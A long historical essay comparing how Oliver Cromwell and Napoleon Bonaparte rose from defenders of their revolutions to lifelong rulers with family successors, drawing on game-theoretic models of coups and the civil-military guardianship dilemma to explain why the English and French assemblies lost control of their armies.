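# From defender of the revolution to hereditary ruler: Cromwell and Napoleon

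## The two revolutions and the offices they created

Oliver Cromwell (1599–1658) and Napoleon Bonaparte (1769–1821) were generals who defended a revolution and then took over the state it had created. Cromwell led the army of the English Parliament, which had defeated King Charles I in a civil war, and governed England, Scotland and Ireland as Lord Protector from December 1653 until he died. Napoleon led armies of the French Republic, seized power in November 1799, and ruled as First Consul and then, from 1804, as Emperor of the French. Both men took power in the name of saving the revolution and ended up holding it for life, with a successor from their own family. Gifford (2022), in *After the revolution*, discusses the pair alongside George Washington and describes as a paradox that all three had to give up some of their revolution's principles to secure its gains and keep their own positions.

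Cromwell was a monarch in all but name. He refused the crown when Parliament offered it in 1657, and no law ever made his office hereditary, yet his son Richard succeeded him. Napoleon, by contrast, took the title of emperor under a constitution that made the throne hereditary in his family.

### England, 1642 to 1658

Charles I and Parliament went to war in 1642 after years of quarrels over taxes, religion and, in the end, command of the kingdom's soldiers. The Long Parliament, which had first met in 1640, reorganised its forces in 1645 into the New Model Army, a single national force under Sir Thomas Fairfax, and had won the war by the summer of 1646. Negotiations with the king then dragged on and failed. The University of Exeter's *Oliver Cromwell* attributes this partly to the army, large sections of which would not accept the terms, and partly to Charles's refusal to face his situation.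 Fighting broke out again in 1648, and that December soldiers kept the members who still wanted a deal with the king out of the House of Commons.

Opponents nicknamed what was left of Parliament the Rump. It set up a court to try Charles, who was executed on 30 January 1649, and it abolished the monarchy soon afterwards. For the next four years this single chamber made the laws and oversaw the government. The army's leaders regarded it as a stopgap. According to the Cromwell Association's *The Protectorate*, they wanted reform of the courts, relief for the poor and a godlier society, and they wanted the Rump to settle a constitution and then dissolve itself. When it pressed ahead with a constitutional bill they thought dangerous, Cromwell used soldiers to expel it on 20 April 1653.

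England went through two more governments before the year was out. Cromwell and his officers picked about 140 men they judged godly and friendly to reform, and on 4 July he handed them supreme power. They became known as the Nominated Assembly, or Barebone's Parliament. Its radical members wanted to abolish the existing church and legal arrangements before anyone had agreed on replacements. The moderates lost patience and on 12 December signed a letter resigning their powers to Cromwell. Four days later he took an oath in Westminster Hall as Lord Protector. The oath bound him to a written constitution, the Instrument of Government, which Major General John Lambert had apparently begun drafting that autumn.

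The new regime, the Protectorate, lasted longer than the republic's other experiments in government, but Cromwell still quarrelled with its parliaments, and for a time he ran England through his major-generals. In 1657 Parliament replaced the Instrument of Government with the Humble Petition and Advice, a constitution that first offered him the crown and, in its revised form, let him name his successor. He died on 3 September 1658. His son Richard ruled for about eight months before an army coup removed him, and the Stuart monarchy returned in the spring of 1660.

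### France, 1789 to 1804

In 1789 Louis XVI, who had run out of money, summoned the Estates General, a representative body that had not met since 1614. The commoners' deputies declared themselves a National Assembly. They abolished feudal privileges and wrote a constitution that left the king in office with limited powers. War with Austria, which France declared in April 1792, destroyed that compromise. A newly elected National Convention proclaimed a republic in September and had Louis guillotined in January 1793. With foreign armies on French soil and revolt in the provinces, the Convention gave sweeping powers to a committee of its members, the Committee of Public Safety. During the Terror of 1793 and 1794, courts condemned about 17,000 people to death. The Terror eased after July 1794, when the Convention turned on Maximilien Robespierre, the Committee's best-known member.

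According to Liberty, Equality, Fraternity's *The Napoleonic Experience*, the French armies fought to save the Republic until 1794, then carried the war to their neighbours. The constitution of 1795 gave the Republic a five-man executive, the Directory, and two elected chambers. The Council of Five Hundred proposed laws, and the Council of Ancients accepted or rejected them. The Directory found its armies expensive and encouraged its generals to levy tribute on the people they had "liberated". The generals, far from Paris and paying their own troops, acted increasingly on their own.

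By 1799 several leading politicians, including Emmanuel Sieyès, a member of the Directory, wanted a stronger executive and needed a general to get it. Napoleon had just come back from Egypt. In the Brumaire coup of 9 and 10 November 1799, named after a month in the revolutionary calendar, soldiers broke up a sitting of the deputies and the Directory fell. The Consulate, a government of three consuls, replaced it, and in December a new constitution made Napoleon First Consul for ten years. He became consul for life in 1802 and emperor in 1804. Each step was enacted by a senatus-consulte, a decree by which the Senate could change the constitution without the elected chambers. Each step also had a plebiscite, a yes-or-no vote by male citizens on a measure the government had already decided.

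### The two generals on the eve of power

Cromwell was five days short of his fifty-fourth birthday when he expelled the Rump. He came from a gentry family of modest means in Huntingdon, farmed, and turned to radical puritanism in the 1630s. He had sat in Parliament in 1628–29 and again from 1640. He probably had no military experience before 1642, according to Cambridge University Library's *Cromwell the Soldier*. He entered the war as captain of a troop of horse he had raised himself, and within a year he was a colonel. The National Army Museum's *Oliver Cromwell* credits his cavalry with decisive charges at Marston Moor (1644) and Naseby (1645), and counts Preston, in August 1648, as the first major battle he fought in full command. He was the third man to sign the king's death warrant. He spent the next two years campaigning in Ireland, where his troops massacred soldiers and civilians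 at Drogheda and Wexford, and then in Scotland. Parliament made him lord general, its commander-in-chief, in the summer of 1650, and his victory at Worcester on 3 September 1651 was his last in the field.

Cromwell's political ties are harder to identify. He was still a member of the Rump when he dissolved it, but Gaunt, in *Cromwell’s contribution to Parliament’s military victories, 1642-51*, argues that he dealt with it as the head of the army and led no party or clear group inside it.

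Napoleon was thirty at the time of Brumaire. His family belonged to the minor nobility of Corsica, and he had gone through French military schools into the artillery. He rose from captain to brigadier general in the course of 1793, after commanding the guns at the siege of Toulon. The fall of Robespierre nearly ended his career, as the new authorities dismissed and briefly detained him. He recovered by putting down a revolt in Paris on 5 October 1795, which helped the Directory into office. The following year he took 40,000 ill-equipped men into Italy, drove out the Austrians and then negotiated the peace treaty himself. His Egyptian campaign went badly. The British destroyed his fleet and cut off his army, and he returned to France without it. Clever propaganda had kept the French public ignorant of his troubles. He reached Paris on 16 October 1799, twenty-four days before the coup.

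Napoleon had never sat in a French assembly, and he was ten years too young to serve on the Directory. But he was famous, he had an understanding with Sieyès, and his brother Lucien was presiding over the Council of Five Hundred.

### What a Lord Protector and a First Consul were

"Lord Protector" was an old English title for a regent, someone who governed while the king was a child or otherwise unable to rule. The Instrument of Government gave the title to the head of state in a country without a king. Cromwell was to hold the office for life, and on his death the council was to elect another Protector. He could do few important things alone. To deploy the armed forces, he needed the consent of Parliament while it sat and of the council at other times. The council had thirteen to twenty-one members, whom he could not dismiss at will. Parliament was a single chamber with up to 460 elected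 members from England, Wales, Scotland and Ireland, and a new one was due every three years. The council could and did handle routine business without Cromwell, who attended just under 40% of its formal meetings by the Cromwell Association's estimate.

The French took the word "consul" from the Roman republic, where two consuls shared power as equals for a year. Napoleon, as First Consul, had far more power than his two colleagues. Under the constitution of December 1799, which UNJF's *Constitution du 22 Frimaire An VIII* reproduces, the second and third consuls could give an opinion on most government business and record it in a register, but the First Consul then decided alone. He could appoint and dismiss ministers, army officers and local administrators at will. His term was ten years, with no limit on the number of terms.

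Three assemblies served alongside him, but only the government could propose laws. The Tribunate, with 100 members, debated bills, and the Legislative Body, with 300, voted on them by secret ballot without discussing them. The Senate, whose members sat for life and would eventually number eighty, chose the members of the other two and could annul acts it found unconstitutional.

On paper, Cromwell started with a long tenure but shared his powers, while Napoleon had a limited tenure but shared power with very few people.

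### Four things that are easy to confuse

Archontology's *Bonaparte, Napoléon* takes its main dates for Napoleon's rise from the official gazettes of the time. The English dates follow the calendar then used in England, which ran ten days behind the one used in most of continental Europe.

| | Cromwell | Napoleon |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure of power | 20 April 1653 | 9–10 November 1799 |
| First constitution | 16 December 1653 | 13 December 1799 |
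| Tenure for life | 16 December 1653 | 2 August 1802 |
| Offer of a crown | 31 March 1657; refused 8 May | 18 May 1804; accepted the same day |
| Succession | Son Richard, September 1658 | Hereditary by law from 18 May 1804; son declared successor 22 June 1815 |
| Fall | Richard, spring 1659 | 11 April 1814, and again 22 June 1815 |

Personal rule, tenure for life, a royal title and a hereditary throne are distinct. Napoleon eventually had all four, but he acquired them at different dates, and Cromwell never had them all.

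Personal rule means that one person decides what the government does. Napoleon had this power in law from the end of 1799, when he was still an official with a fixed term. Cromwell's case is less clear. The Cromwell Association stresses how little the Protector could do without Parliament or council, while the National Army Museum calls England under the major-generals virtually a military dictatorship. These views are partly compatible, because the constitution limited what Cromwell could do alone, but the regime depended on an army loyal to him.

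Tenure for life means only that no date or election ends the office. Cromwell had it from his first day as Protector, while Napoleon waited almost three years for it. Life tenure alone does not make someone a ruler, since French senators had it too.

A ruler can have royal ceremony without a royal title. In June 1657, weeks after refusing the crown, Cromwell sat in Edward I's coronation chair in Westminster Hall and received a sceptre and a robe of purple velvet lined with ermine. Smith (2015), in *The Monarchical Republic of Oliver Cromwell*, calls the regime a republic with traces of a monarchy, which seems about right. In France, *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* treats the Republic as essentially gone by the end of 1802, some seventeen months before there was an emperor. Yet the constitution of 1804 opens by entrusting "the government of the French Republic" to an emperor, in the translation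 in Buffalo State's *Constitution of the Year XII*.

Hereditary succession, strictly defined, is a legal rule that passes an office on by birth. England had no such rule for its Protectors. The Instrument of Government made the office "elective and not hereditary" (Fordham University, *Commonwealth Instrument of Government, 1653*), and in December 1654 Parliament voted for the same words in its own draft constitution (published by the Constitution Society). Even the crown that Parliament offered in 1657 may not have been hereditary, according to an argument by the historian Jonathan Fitzgibbons that Smith thinks is possible. Richard followed his father because the constitution of 1657 allowed a Protector to name his successor. Whether Oliver ever did so is disputed. The University of Exeter's account says that he apparently chose Richard in his last hours, but *Reassessing the nomination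 of Richard Cromwell* (Fitzgibbons, 2024) finds no good evidence that he chose anyone and concludes that the council made the decision after his death.

Napoleon's rules of succession were more specific. The constitution of 1804 passed the throne down the male line by order of birth and permanently excluded women and their descendants. Because Napoleon had no legitimate child at the time, it allowed him to adopt a nephew and placed his brothers Joseph and Louis next in line.

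## Why the assemblies could not control the armies that defended them

The assemblies of both revolutions had begun to lose control of their soldiers years before Cromwell or Napoleon held political office. The English army forced its will on Parliament twice, in the summer of 1647 and in December 1648. In France, politicians called in soldiers, first against a Paris crowd and then to overturn the result of an election.

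### The quarrel of 1647

With the king beaten, Parliament had little reason to keep paying for the New Model Army, and in February and March 1647 it voted to break the army up. According to Liberty Fund's *Politics and the Army in the English Civil War Part 1*, 12,600 of Fairfax's men were to reconquer Ireland: 3,000 horse, 1,200 dragoons (mounted infantry) and 8,400 foot. England would keep 5,400 horse, 1,000 dragoons and about 10,000 foot, with the foot serving only in garrisons. The Commons also voted that no officer under Fairfax should rank above colonel and that no member of the House should hold a command in England, and either rule would have removed Cromwell from his post.

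Parliament's pay offer was poor. The RAPC Association's *Notes on Army Pay 1642 to 1711* puts the infantry's pay 18 weeks behind and the cavalry's 42 weeks. At the standard rates of eightpence a day for a foot soldier and two shillings for a trooper, Parliament owed each foot soldier £4.20 and each trooper £29.40 in decimal money. It offered six weeks' pay, or £1.40 and £4.20, and weak security for the rest. The soldiers also wanted an indemnity, a legal guarantee that nobody could prosecute them for things they had done under orders, such as seizing horses. Parliament promised one, but the men thought the resulting act inadequate.

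Some of the soldiers started a petition in March. Parliament declared anyone who continued with it an enemy of the state. The regiments then elected two representatives each, known as agitators, which then meant little more than "agents". In late May Parliament ordered the regiments to begin disbanding on 1 June, one at a time and in separate places.

The army gathered near Newmarket and on 5 June adopted the Solemn Engagement, which History Today's *New Model Army Sign Solemn Engagement* describes as a formal resolution to stay together until Parliament had met all the army's grievances. The Engagement also set up an army council of the generals, plus two officers and two soldiers from each regiment. The day before, a party of cavalry had taken the king out of Parliament's custody. On 14 June the army declared that it was "not a mere mercenary army, hired to serve any arbitrary power of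 a state". In late July a London crowd broke into Parliament, and the Speakers of both Houses fled to the army for protection. The army marched into London on 6 August.

Historians disagree about how much of this was due to money. The New Model was the best-funded army of the war, yet its infantry received their pay only 76% of the time and its cavalry 58%, according to The Past's *The New Model Army*. Asked in Aspects of History's *Ian Gentles on The New Model Army* how far lack of pay drove the army's radicalism, Gentles, who has written a history of the army, answers "very little". The men had received almost all their current pay for the six months before April 1647, though Gentles does count Parliament's failure to guarantee the older debt as an important grievance. The two sets of figures are consistent if most of the debt was old, and they suggest that the soldiers worried less about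 current wages than about what would happen to them once they had handed in their weapons.

### Pride's Purge

The elected council split in the autumn of 1647 over a radical draft constitution. In November the generals sent the agitators back to their regiments, and from then on the officers spoke for the army.

The second civil war hardened the officers' view of the king, whom they blamed for restarting the bloodshed. Parliament still reopened talks with him. In November 1648 the officers, led by Cromwell's son-in-law Henry Ireton, demanded that he stand trial. On 5 December the Commons voted 129 to 83 that his latest answers were a good enough basis for a settlement.

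Colonel Thomas Pride was at the door of the House the next morning with soldiers and a list of names. Over several days his men arrested about 45 members and turned away some 186 more, and many others stayed away in protest. Ireton had wanted to dissolve Parliament, but sympathetic members persuaded him to purge it instead, which left a House that could still pass laws and vote taxes. Cromwell reached London on the evening of the first day and said, according to a fellow member's memoirs, that he had not known of the plan but was glad of it.

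Pay mattered less in the army's purge of Parliament in December 1648 than it had in 1647. The officers had beaten Charles in two wars, and a restored king would have had good reason to punish them. Their purge created the Rump, which they dissolved in April 1653.

### France, where the politicians sent for the soldiers

The National Convention finished its constitution in the summer of 1795. Its members knew the Convention was unpopular, so they decreed that two-thirds of the seats in the new chambers must go to men from the Convention. Several districts of Paris rose in revolt. On 5 October about 25,000 armed insurgents faced five or six thousand defenders. Paul Barras, the deputy in charge, put Napoleon in command of the artillery. Cannon fire ended the rising within hours, and a few hundred people died. The Convention had already used regular troops against a Paris crowd that May, but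 this time it gave Napoleon command of the army that garrisoned the capital.

The constitution's drafters foresaw some of the danger. They barred the Directory from bringing troops within about 60 kilometres of the chambers without the chambers' consent, but the rule lasted less than two years.

In the spring of 1797 a third of the seats came up for election, and the voters threw out nearly all the old Convention members who were standing. The new majority leaned towards the royalists. Three of the five directors, including Barras, decided to overturn the result and looked for generals to help them. In July, troops marching inside the forbidden zone caused an outcry. Napoleon, then commanding in Italy, had his divisions send in addresses that threatened the royalists, and he lent the directors one of his generals, Pierre Augereau. Augereau's men occupied the chambers before dawn on 4 September,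 and the deputies' own guard did not resist. The remaining deputies annulled the elections in 49 departments, unseated 177 of their colleagues and sentenced some 65 people, including the other two directors, to deportation.

By then the armies abroad were also funding themselves. The Republic's paper money was nearly worthless by early 1796, and the army that Napoleon took into Italy was short of boots as well as wages. That May he imposed a levy of 20 million francs on Lombardy and began paying his men half their wages in coin. An armistice in June cost the Pope another 21 million. A government ordinarily has some hold over an army because it pays the wages, but in Italy Napoleon was paying the soldiers and sending part of the proceeds to Paris to help fund the government.

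### When does an army obey?

Like any state, England and France needed an **armed guardian**, a person or body given force to protect a political order it is not meant to control. Both faced the old problem that a force strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to replace it. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites a count in which coups account for more than two-thirds of the irregular changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002.

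The soldiers' choice can be put as a simple inequality. The army obeys if

w + F ≥ pV − (1 − p)L

where

- w is its pay today,
- F is what the soldiers expect later if they obey (future pay, old debts, safety from prosecution),
- p is the chance that a seizure of power would succeed,
- V is what success would be worth to them, and
- L is the punishment they would suffer if they failed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that power is worth 100 to the army (V), an attempt to seize it succeeds with probability 0.4 (p), and failure brings a loss of 30 (L). A seizure is then worth 40 − 18 = 22. If today's pay is worth 10 and future prospects (F) are worth 15, obedience is worth 25 and the army obeys. If the war ends and the soldiers expect to go home without their arrears, F might drop to 5. Obedience is then worth only 15, and the army has a reason to rebel even though its pay has not been cut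 and it is no stronger. A stronger army must be offered more to stay loyal, because if p were 0.6, a seizure would be worth 48.

*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) makes a related distinction between how desirable an overthrow is and how feasible it is. Feasibility depends partly on what each participant expects the others to do. Parliament could deal with a single regiment that mutinied by refusing to disband. The agitators and the Solemn Engagement made resistance more feasible, without adding any soldiers, by giving each regiment some assurance that the rest would refuse too.

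### Why a promise of future pay is hard to believe

The value to soldiers of a promise of more pay depends on how likely they think Parliament is to keep it. In the example they are 7 short. If Parliament offered them 10, payable next year, they would have to see at least a 70% chance of being paid for the offer to cover the shortfall.

They have good reason to put it lower. By next year the regiments will have given up their arms, p will be close to zero, and Parliament will be able to save the money at no risk. Both sides can foresee this. The soldiers have bargaining power only while they are armed, so they do best to insist on payment before they disband.

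*A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2010) builds its model around this difficulty. A rich elite creates an army to hold down the citizens. If repression fails, the citizens take power but inherit the army, which they cannot disband for another period. The soldiers know that the citizens have no use for them and will disband the army as soon as they can.

Obeying brings a soldier the wage w now and an ordinary worker's income, a, in every later period. A coup costs him the current wage. If it succeeds, he gets the higher income m that soldiers pay themselves under military rule, and if it fails he goes back to a. The model has no further punishment, so L is zero. With β for the weight that people put on the next period relative to this one, the lowest wage that prevents a coup is

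w = [β / (1 − β)] × p × (m − a)

With β = 0.8, m = 5 and a = 1 (again invented numbers), the government must pay each soldier 4, four times what a worker gets, if a coup has a 25% chance of success. At 40% it must pay 6.4. But it cannot pay more than 5, because m is what each soldier would get if the state raised as much tax as it could and gave it all to the army. The required pay reaches 5 when the chance of success is about 31%. Below that the government always prefers to pay, and above it the army attempts a coup. The coup is wasteful, since a binding promise of future wages would leave both soldiers and citizens better off.

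One extension of the model adds a foreign enemy, which has a fixed probability of ceasing to be a threat in each period. The government needs its army for as long as the threat lasts, so its promise to go on paying becomes believable. If the probability is one in four, the limit in the example rises from 31% to 50%, and the government can afford to buy off some armies that would be too dangerous to buy off in peacetime.

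This fits England in 1647 fairly well. The enemy was gone but the army remained, and its quarrel with Parliament was more about debts and guarantees than current wages. *Persistence of Civil Wars* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2009) describes a situation even closer to Parliament's, in which a government can defeat rebels only by building an army strong enough to threaten it. Governments that lose little from a civil war then prefer to keep the army weak and let the war continue. Parliament did not have that choice because it was fighting for its existence.

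McMahon and Slantchev are not persuaded by the 2010 model. They point out that a government cannot disband an army overnight, so the continuing danger of a coup should be reason enough to keep wages high. Parliament's plan for June 1647 suggests an answer to this objection. If regiments disband separately, each one that goes home weakens the rest, and the army loses the power to threaten a coup before the government has paid its debts. The soldiers seem to have understood this, because the Solemn Engagement bound them not to let anyone divide them.

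The 2010 model is less accurate about what the army wanted. In the model, soldiers seize power to pay themselves as much as possible. But the New Model Army left the government to Parliament in 1647 and to a remnant of Parliament in 1648, and according to Gentles, pay explains little of its politics.

Money and legal protection did eventually get rid of the army. After the monarchy returned in 1660, General George Monck had to disband it. Appleby, in *Cromwell’s Whelps*, finds that the soldiers were interested only in their arrears and an indemnity, and that Monck in effect paid them off. Soldiers had made the same two demands in 1647, though many of the men were different by 1660.

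### Keeping the army small

Besley and Robinson (2010), in *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes*, study a government's earlier choice of how strong an army to build when it knows the army might turn on it. Amegashie (2014), in *Regime Spoiler or Regime Pawn*, summarizes their finding that, in a two-period model, a ruler who can commit to a high wage in the second period pays it and keeps the army loyal, while a ruler who cannot commit builds a small army so that no coup is worth trying.

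Neither Parliament nor the French assemblies could follow this advice when it would have helped. With a small army in 1645, Parliament would probably have lost to the king, and France in the 1790s was at war with much of Europe. Parliament did try to shrink its army in 1647, but by then the army was large and had to consent to its own reduction. McMahon and Slantchev object that coups never happen in this model's equilibrium, so it cannot explain why real ones do. The model is a good account of what Parliament wanted but explains little about why Parliament failed.

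### Does a stronger enemy make the army more dangerous?

McMahon and Slantchev disagree with the usual form of the dilemma, in which a worse outside threat requires a bigger army and a bigger army increases the danger of a coup. They think the second claim is wrong because a general who takes over the government still faces the enemy, so he has to beat the government and then the enemy.

Write S for the army's effective strength, which is the general's competence multiplied by the resources the ruler provides. The government's own defences have strength 1 and the outside threat has strength T. Against an opponent of strength X, the army wins with probability S / (S + X). Ruling is worth 1 to the general, his place under the present ruler is worth b, and attempting a coup costs him c whether or not it works. A loyal general collects b if he defeats the enemy. A disloyal one collects 1 if he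 wins both fights, less c. Comparing the two, he stays loyal when

T ≥ (S / c) × [S / (S + 1) − (b + c)]

If S is 4, b is 0.25 and c is 0.3, the right-hand side is about 3.3. Facing an enemy of strength 2, the general expects 0.17 from loyalty and 0.23 from a coup, so he rebels. Facing an enemy of strength 5, he expects 0.11 from loyalty and 0.06 from a coup, so he stays loyal.

In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a ruler who knows how serious a threat is can always prevent a coup by matching the army's resources to the threat, though this sometimes leaves the army too weak for its job. The risk of a coup arises when only the general knows how serious the threat is. A ruler who fears a large threat gives the army more, but still tends to hold something back for fear of a coup, so the army may be too weak if the threat is as large as feared. If the threat is actually small, the general has enough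 resources to overthrow the ruler and does so. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that coups come from disagreement about the danger rather than from the danger itself.

The timing of events in England supports the first part of the model. The New Model Army defied Parliament about a year after defeating the king, and purged it less than four months after Preston. In between, with royalists and a Scottish army in the field, it fought for the Parliament it had just humiliated. The part about information fits less well. Parliament could see in 1647 that the danger had shrunk, and it tried to cut the army's resources, as the model recommends. But the army refused, which the general in the model cannot do. In 1648 the officers and the majority in the Commons disagreed less about how big the threat was than about what it was, since the officers thought it was the king and the majority wanted to make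 him part of the settlement.

McMahon and Slantchev also find that a ruler does best to choose generals from the groups that gain most from the existing order. Parliament did the opposite in April 1645, when its Self-Denying Ordinance required members of both Houses to give up their commands, with Cromwell as the best-known exception. Parliament wanted a more effective army and got one, but most of the army's commanders no longer sat in the body they served. Meng and Paine argue in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that regimes founded in rebellion tend to last because their leaders share power with the commanders who fought beside them. Some officers won seats at by-elections after 1645, but the votes of March 1647 would have made those who stayed in England choose between the House and the army.

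### Where the French case escapes the models

The foreign-enemy result suggests that the Directory should have had less to fear from its army, since it was at war for its whole existence. This only partly fits 1797. Austria had agreed to preliminary peace terms in April, and the newly elected deputies were hostile to the generals, so the army's prospects were getting worse if it stayed loyal and peace came. Both Acemoglu and colleagues and McMahon and Slantchev would expect trouble under these conditions.

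Yet the soldiers of 1795 and 1797 were obeying orders. None of these models covers a divided government in which one part sends the army against another. Amegashie comes closer by separating whether the army will overthrow the ruler from whether it will fight for the ruler against a crowd. Paine's *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* likewise treats standing aside as a form of disloyalty, which tempts competent armies in particular because they often survive a change of regime intact. The deputies' guard stood aside in September 1797. But both models still assume a ruler whose enemies are outside the government. In 1797 three directors and a large part of the legislature each had a constitutional claim to command, and Augereau's troops decided which claim prevailed.

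The other gap concerns money. Acemoglu and colleagues consider wealth such as oil, which makes coups more tempting because soldiers can capture it by taking power, but Napoleon's army already had its Italian revenue. In the first example, obedience was worth 25 to the army and seizing power was worth 22. If 8 of the army's 10 in pay came from conquered territory whether or not it obeyed, obedience would still be worth 25, but seizing power would be worth 30. The government could threaten to withhold only the other 2.

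The interventions also made later ones easier. After September 1797 the chambers sat only as long as the directors and their generals allowed it, and French politicians had seen how few troops it took to undo a national election. When Sieyès looked for a general in 1799, he was using a method the Directory had tried two years earlier.

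## How each general took power and who had asked him to

Cromwell and Napoleon both said that others had called them to power. Cromwell told Parliament in September 1654, "I called not myself to this place." In a proclamation on the night of his coup, Napoleon said that the Council of Ancients had called him and that he had answered. Both statements contain some truth. How much depends on who did the asking, what they hoped to keep, whether they could have refused, and how real the danger they cited was.

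### The expulsion of the Rump

No one with legal authority asked Cromwell to expel the Rump. The pressure came from his own officers, and in March 1653 he was still resisting it. According to Gardiner's *History of the Commonwealth and Protectorate*, the Council of Officers resolved on 11 March to turn the members out, but Cromwell and Colonel John Desborough dissuaded them. Cromwell asked the officers what they would call themselves once they had destroyed Parliament. They answered that they would call a new one. He replied that Parliament was then not the supreme power, but "that is the supreme power that calls it". His objection was sound, and it also applied to almost everything he did later that year.

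Some of the Rump's leaders wanted a general who would take orders, and they were rumoured to be consulting Fairfax and Lambert. On 15 April Cromwell returned to the House after a month away and argued for a general election. One of the leaders replied that it was high time to choose a new general. Cromwell offered to resign, but no officer dared to take his place, and he stayed.

Cromwell and the Rump were quarrelling over a bill that would set the rules for the next Parliament. On 19 April he met about twenty members at his lodgings in Whitehall. He wanted the Rump to hand its authority to a small group of trustworthy men, who would govern until the country was ready for elections. The members disliked the idea, but late that night some of them promised to try to delay the bill until the two sides had met again. The next morning the House rushed it forward anyway.

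When Cromwell heard, he came with soldiers. He wore plain black clothes and grey worsted stockings, which Gardiner takes as a sign that he had not meant to appear in the House that day. He sat through the debate until the Speaker put the final question. Then he stood up and praised the Parliament's early work, before condemning its injustice and self-interest and calling some of the members drunkards and whoremasters. He had thirty or forty musketeers clear the room. As the members left, he told them that they had forced him to do it, and that he had begged God to kill him rather than give him such work. He took the bill from the clerk and left with it under his cloak. That afternoon he also dismissed the Council of State, where John Bradshaw, the judge who had presided over the king's trial, told him that only Parliament could dissolve itself.

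The officers published their reasons within days. In the *Declaration by the Lord General and the Council* they described themselves as "led by necessity and Providence", and accused the Rump of planning to fill its empty seats with like-minded men and continue sitting indefinitely. Gardiner largely believes this, and thinks the sitting members would have kept their seats and decided which newcomers were fit to join them. UK Parliament's *Rump dissolved* likewise describes a House concerned mainly with its own survival. Worden (1974), in *The army apologias*, argues that the bill provided for completely fresh elections, and that Cromwell objected at the time to something else. The bill's text would settle whether it provided for fresh elections, but it has apparently not survived.

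By their own account, the officers had asked the Rump to give power to "known persons, men fearing God", in the hope that the people might in time forget monarchy. So they were not defending free elections, whatever the bill contained. Gardiner thinks they also feared that voters would return a majority of Presbyterians, who favoured a single national church and had wanted a deal with the king.

Few people supported the Rump, and Gardiner judges that for a while Cromwell was the most applauded man in England. Newsletters reported petitions in Kent, Essex and Wiltshire for him to become Protector, and a gentleman hung a picture of him in the London Exchange, with three crowns and verses urging him to "ascend three thrones". Cromwell laughed it off. But when six aldermen and thirty-one common councillors of London petitioned him in May to bring back the old Parliament, he scolded them, and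 the new Council of State ordered the dismissal of the three who held paid government posts. A Welshman who urged him to restore Charles II went to prison. Because people were punished for asking him to restore Parliament or the king, but not for asking him to take more power, the requests in his favour are poor evidence of what the country wanted.

### The assembly he summoned, and its surrender

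Cromwell now needed a body to govern the country. His most religious general, Thomas Harrison, wanted about seventy members, on the model of the ancient Jewish council, while Lambert preferred a small executive. The officers settled on a larger assembly. They asked the independent congregations for names and then reviewed the lists themselves. The original lists survive for three counties, and the officers replaced four of the thirteen names on them. Cromwell then signed and sealed the letters summoning the members, according to British History Online's *House of Commons Journal Volume 7*. In his opening speech of 4 July, printed in *Cromwell's Letters and Speeches*, he handed his authority over to them.

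Five months later most of the assembly's members handed power back to Cromwell. The assembly had split over the church. In November it voted 58 to 41 to abolish patronage, the right of certain landowners to appoint parish clergy. On 10 December it rejected, by 56 to 54, the first part of a scheme that would have removed unfit ministers but kept tithes, the levy on farm produce that supported the clergy. The moderates took the rejection as a vote to leave ministers without a secure income.

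They spent that Sunday making plans, and on Monday 12 December they came to the House early, before most of their opponents. Sir Charles Wolseley moved that the assembly return its powers to Cromwell. When an opponent began to defend the assembly, the Speaker, Francis Rouse, left the chair without calling a vote and walked to Whitehall with about forty members. Around thirty stayed behind. Two army officers asked them to leave. The members replied that the General had called them there, and that they would go only if he ordered it. The officers could show no such order, so they fetched soldiers.

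Within days nearly eighty members, a clear majority of the assembly, had signed the surrender. They had more freedom to refuse than the Rump, since soldiers did not force them to sign. But they never risked a vote on it, and soldiers removed the people most likely to protest. The powers they returned were only those Cromwell had given them in July, so if he had no right to those powers after expelling the Rump, the surrender could not give him one.

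Cromwell later swore that he had not known "one tittle" of the plan beforehand. Gardiner believes him, partly because the officers would surely have produced an order from him if they had one, but suspects that he deliberately asked no questions. His enemies thought he had arranged it all. *Making the Instrument of Government* (1967) quotes the republican general Edmund Ludlow, who claimed that Cromwell frightened lawyers and clergy with talk of the radicals and then offered them his protection. The minister Richard Baxter similarly thought that Cromwell could conjure up terrifying radicals "at pleasure" so that people would run to him for refuge.

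The danger from the radicals was real but exaggerated. Preachers at Blackfriars were demanding the rule of the saints, and there was talk of replacing English law with the law of Moses, but Gardiner finds that the House itself never proposed this. Some of the members who helped to defeat the scheme of 10 December objected only to its details. The moderates had won control of the Council of State on 1 November, when enough of them turned up, and could have outvoted the radicals by attending more often.

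Wolseley had warned that the radicals threatened the officers' pay, the Court of Chancery and the property of patrons, and the moderates expected a stronger government to protect all three. The new constitution gave three of them, Wolseley, his seconder William Sydenham and Speaker Rouse, seats on the Protector's council.

### Lambert's offer

Lambert had prepared the new office before the assembly gave up power. He and his allies had been working on a constitution since about the middle of October, and in late November he presided over a meeting of officers to discuss it. They apparently offered Cromwell the title of king. Gardiner dates Cromwell's refusal to about 1 December but admits that the evidence is thin. Cromwell also seems to have been unwilling to use soldiers against a second assembly, and Lambert left London disappointed.

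The surrender of 12 December removed that difficulty. Lambert brought out his draft the next day, without the royal title, and by the 15th he and Cromwell had agreed on the text. A hostile pamphlet of 1655 described most of the officers walking up and down in the outer rooms while a few men did the business inside.

Cromwell explained in 1654 why he had changed his mind. He said that the assembly's resignation had left him with unlimited power over three nations, and that the Instrument of Government gave him no new power but bound him to act with a council and later with Parliament. This is a fair comparison of his power before and after the Instrument, but it leaves out that he had unlimited power because he had expelled one Parliament and then summoned its replacement himself. He could also have limited his power by calling an election.

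Lambert expected to keep a large share of the government. He led the army's party on the new council and would be an obvious candidate when the council elected the next Protector.

### Did providence give him a title?

The first Protectorate Parliament met in September 1654 and immediately debated who had asked Cromwell to rule. *Guibon Goddard's Journal*, kept by the member for King's Lynn, records the arguments Cromwell's supporters made on 11 September. They said that God's providence had set a seal on the government, that the power of the sword also came from God, and that counties and cities had sent addresses of approval. They also pointed to the election returns, in which voters had promised not to alter the government, and finally pleaded necessity.

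Their opponents answered each point. They said that God permits many things he does not approve of, and that otherwise a highway robber could claim providence for every purse he took. If force gave a right to rule, they argued, the Ottoman sultan had a better right than any Christian prince. The addresses had thanked Cromwell for rescuing the country from the nominated assembly, but thanking him did not make him the source of lawful government. They also objected that the court itself had written the promise in the election returns and sent it out for the voters to seal.

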